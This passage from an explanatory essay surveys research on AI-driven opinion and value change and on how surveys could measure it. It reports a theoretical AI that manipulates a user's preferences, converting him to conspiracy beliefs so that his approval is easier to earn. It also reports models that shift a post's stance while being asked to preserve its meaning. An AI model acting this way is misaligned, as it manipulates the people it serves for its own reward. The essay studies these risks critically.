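People might also lose trust in an AI that keeps misleading them, which would give them some protection. An extension of the model allows trust to vary between people and to change slowly, but it still requires the combined strength of the loop to stay above the threshold. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people trusted the AI from the start and came to trust it less only after feedback about its failures. Even among participants who learned that it had argued for a false position four times in a row, reliance on the AI fell to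 roughly chance level only for those who had been very confident of their own answer beforehand. Nobody can give that kind of feedback on a question such as how much achievement should matter.

Outside evidence could also break the loop. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and AI models' ability to learn from sources other than people. A model might also learn to recognise its own claims when people repeat them. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes training models to discount second-hand reports. In a simulated loop, where each round added AI reports and human repetitions of them but no new evidence, this training reduced several measures of error by 65% to 91% on average. The simulation labelled each report with its source, but posts on the internet usually lack such labels.

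Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach a more mixed conclusion with a different model. Each person receives one piece of evidence at the start, then learns from other people and from an AI trained on everyone's beliefs. Some ways of weighting the AI's training data reliably improve what people learn across a range of plausible societies if the AI retrains slowly enough, but none do if it retrains too quickly. Separate AIs that each learn from one community or about one topic improve learning in every society the model covers.

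In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people end up agreeing even without AI, and AI changes only what they agree on. So if a population's opinions converge, researchers can't take the convergence itself as evidence of AI's influence.

### When there is no true answer

The lake has a true temperature, but there may be no correct weight to give achievement relative to family. If there isn't, a population's shared priority can't be false, so the theorem about false beliefs doesn't apply. The loop could still make people too sure of a priority to reconsider it. There is also less reason to pool priorities, because averaging 100 measurements of one lake reduces error, but averaging 100 people's priorities removes real differences between them.

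*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models values directly and describes a "trust trap". Users trust an assistant that closely matches their values, so they consult it more often and it influences them more. If the assistant's picture of a user doesn't change, that influence holds the user to the values they started with. Surveys of a society in this trap might show no change, even if the society's values would have moved considerably without AI.

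### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop with language models in place of people. They used 100 agents, all run by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, and gave them opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis.

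In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", which was run by the same model as the agents. The instructions described it as an expert, but it took its beliefs from the group. The agents then updated their opinions according to how much trust the researchers had assigned them. A larger model rated every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with the most extreme stances at the two ends.

After 200 rounds, the opinions were far less varied, and on all four topics they had gathered near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, the average started near the middle and ended near 0.9. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

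The instructions may have produced part of that result. They limited each belief to fewer than ten words, required an unambiguous stance and forbade calling the issue complex, so agents that would otherwise have answered "it depends" had to pick a side. All the agents also ran on the same model and probably shared its leanings, so they may have agreed more readily than 100 people would.

The consultation instructions also asked for a belief chosen from those already in the group, and copying reduces variety even if nobody persuades anyone. Suppose that in every round each of 100 agents copies a statement at random from the previous round. The chance that two agents hold different statements then falls by 1% per round, and after 200 rounds only

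0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

of the original variety is left. Random copying wouldn't favour extreme views, so it can't account for the whole pattern. But to estimate the authority's influence, researchers would need to compare these runs with others in which the agents copy each other at random.

The simulation shows that this loop can produce agreement on questions of opinion, but it can't show how often people consult an AI about such questions or how stubborn they are when they do.

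### AI that edits what people tell each other

AI can also influence people who never consult it, by changing what others write to them. LinkedIn offered to improve users' posts with AI for more than two years before dropping the feature. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute tested what such editing does. They gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked the models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the original voice and meaning. Text classifiers then scored each version's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

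The models changed the opinions anyway, and models from different companies mostly pushed them in similar directions. For example, they made posts more favourable to gun control and feminism and less favourable to atheism. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* adds that they favoured legalising marijuana and opposed the death penalty.

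Some of this shift may reflect a general tendency to sound positive rather than a political leaning. Gemma 3, the Google model used for the main analysis, made posts on one set of topics more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and to everything else in the set except atheism.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models for their own opinions. Models that favoured a position tended to edit posts towards it, but the correlation was only 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion and still edited posts against it. Researchers who try to predict an assistant's influence from a questionnaire or a set of dilemmas could therefore get the direction wrong.

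To find out what happens when such edits spread, the researchers adapted a standard model of how opinions form. Each person keeps a starting opinion and mixes it with what they read from the people they follow:

new opinion = k × starting opinion + (1 − k) × average opinion in the posts they read.

Here k is the person's stubbornness. AI editing moves every post part of the way towards a fixed point, so it acts like an extra neighbour whom everyone follows and whose opinion never changes.

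Suppose everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3 and the average opinion is 0.40. The AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.60, which raises the average post by 0.02. People read those posts and their average opinion rises to 0.414. They write new posts from that position, the AI edits them upwards again, and the average rises to 0.423. It levels off at about 0.438, a total shift of 0.038, or nearly twice the original edit. In this simple version, where all opinions pass through the AI and people influence each other equally, the multiplier is

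(1 − k) / (k + (1 − k) × d),

where d is the share of the distance that the AI moves each post, here 0.1. If people had a stubbornness of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the multiplier would rise from 1.9 to 4.7.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran the model on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections, using the edits they had measured for Gemma 3. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion moved in the AI's direction by up to 8.9 times the average change from a single edit. It moved furthest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

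The study used a real network and real edits but simulated people's reactions. The researchers chose how stubborn the users were and what they initially believed, and the size of the shift depends heavily on both. Real users might reject an edit that overstates their view or skim past posts that sound machine-written. The 8.9 is also a ratio, so the shift could be tiny if the original edit was even smaller. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that measuring the effect across a network requires a large study with real users. The simulation alone can show how small edits could add up, but it can't be used to estimate how far they have moved anyone's views.

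The researchers also recreated "Explain this post", a feature of X in which the chatbot Grok adds context to other people's posts. On 78 posts about abortion, Grok's claims supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. When the researchers removed one instruction, which told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A platform can therefore change its influence by editing a sentence, without replacing the model. A study that records only model versions would miss such a change, so researchers also need dated copies of the instructions.

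### Satisfying preferences by changing them

Tsirtsis and colleagues' AI has a fixed leaning, but an AI can also acquire a leaning from how a company trains it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems whose goal is to satisfy preferences they can influence.

In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three steps of conspiracy theories score

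−100 + 100 + 100 = +100.

An AI that maximises Bob's approval at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. It will do this even without any goal concerning his beliefs, because he is easier to please once converted.

Using a different version of Bob as the judge doesn't solve the problem. If the AI always follows his initial preferences, and he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one even if he would have changed his mind. If it follows his final preferences, it has an incentive to manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues also consider an AI that acts only if every possible version of Bob would prefer the result to no action. This AI would be safe, but in many cases it couldn't act. They compare eight objectives and find a serious flaw in each.

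These deliberately simple examples prove that such an incentive can exist, but not that any commercial assistant has changed what its users want. They suggest that if companies train assistants on user approval, users may drift towards wanting what an assistant can easily supply, such as reassurance or entertainment, and away from what it can't, such as the company of neighbours. Research on values could test this prediction.

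Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the AI had taken no action. This applies the same counterfactual to one person instead of a society. They acknowledge that this baseline is hard to determine in practice. We can at least imagine switching the AI off for one person, but when AI is built into search, schoolwork and other people's messages, it isn't clear what "no action" would mean.

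### Culture that no longer depends on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the argument furthest. It treats ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread, much as genes do. Until now, they have all needed people to carry them. A belief that badly harmed its believers tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI comes to create, pass on and select much of culture, ideas could spread because they suit AI systems, and this limit would weaken.

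Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney entered the text that companies use to train later models. People could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney with a few lines of prompting.

The actual harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues say, but the case matters for measurement. If a trait of one company's model can spread to another company's model through public text, users of rival assistants are not fully separate groups. Comparing them would understate the trait's influence, even if the companies trained their models independently.

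Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change, which would leave societies less time to notice and resist a harmful idea. Infrequent surveys would miss more of the change.

Their argument is about the long term, and the paper has little data on whether people's values have begun to change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also assume that people will keep handing cultural work to AI, but people may resist, as podcast speakers seem to have done once they recognised "delve" as a chatbot's word.

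### One series of readings, several explanations

Suppose that a loop of this kind is running and that one AI has reached everyone at about the same time. A researcher has a long series of survey results and wants to know what happened. Every result combines two things:

reading = true average of the value + instrument error.

The true average can change because of AI or for other reasons. Let A be AI's effect on people's values, O the change that would have happened anyway, and E the change in instrument error, for instance because AI now writes some of the answers. Then

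change in the reading = A + O + E.

The survey supplies only the total. If the reading rises by 0.10 SD, all of these explanations fit it equally well:

| What happened | A | O | E | Change in the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI changed people's values | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Nobody's values changed | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Other events changed people's values | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| AI had a larger effect, which other events partly cancelled | 0.15 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

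More interviews or more countries would only make the 0.10 more precise. Another year of data adds one reading and three new unknowns. The date of the change doesn't help much in telling A and E apart either, because both begin when the AI spreads.

Researchers need evidence from outside the series to separate these terms, and they have to arrange for most of it early. Each of the methods described in earlier sections removes a different ambiguity.

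| Arranged in advance | What it separates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions, asked for years before AI spread | A new change from an old trend | What caused the new change |
| A random part of each sample that answers unchanged questions in person | Changed values from changed measurement (E) | Whether AI or something else changed the values |
| Repeated interviews with the same people | A lasting shift from a passing one | The cause of the lasting shift |
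| A comparison population with little or no AI | AI's effect (A) from other causes (O) | Influence that reaches the comparison population indirectly |
| Published predictions and dated records of each model and its instructions | The effect of one model from a slow trend | Any effect that all the models share |

To see how they work together, suppose the full survey shows a rise of 0.10 SD, but the people interviewed in person show a rise of only 0.07. If interviews are free of AI's influence on measurement, E is 0.03 and A + O is 0.07. A comparison population without AI, also interviewed in person, showed a rise of 0.05. If the two populations would otherwise have moved in parallel, O is 0.05 and A is 0.02. Without the comparison population, the researcher could not separate A from O.

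Nobody can fill that gap later. A researcher in 2035 could still hire interviewers to check the online answers, but couldn't survey people as they were in 2021 or find adults whom AI had never influenced.

The loop creates another difficulty because AI can amplify the effects of other causes. Suppose a war would have raised the value people place on security by 0.04 SD without AI. With AI, models learn from worried people and reinforce the worry, so the rise is 0.06 SD. Without the war, AI would have had no effect on security. AI's effect, compared with the same society without AI, is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02 SD. The war's effect, compared with the same society without the war, is 0.06 − 0 = 0.06 SD. These effects add up to 0.08 SD, more than the whole change, so we can't divide the rise into separate shares for AI and the war, though we can still ask what difference AI made.

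Even when everyone is exposed to AI, researchers can set limits on its effect if they have a long record of how much a value moved before AI. Suppose the value never moved by more than 0.08 SD in either direction over earlier periods of the same length. If other causes stayed within that range, a corrected rise of 0.07 would put AI's effect between −0.01 and 0.15, so even its direction would be uncertain. A corrected rise of 0.30 would put the effect between 0.22 and 0.38, unless something else unprecedented happened in the same years.
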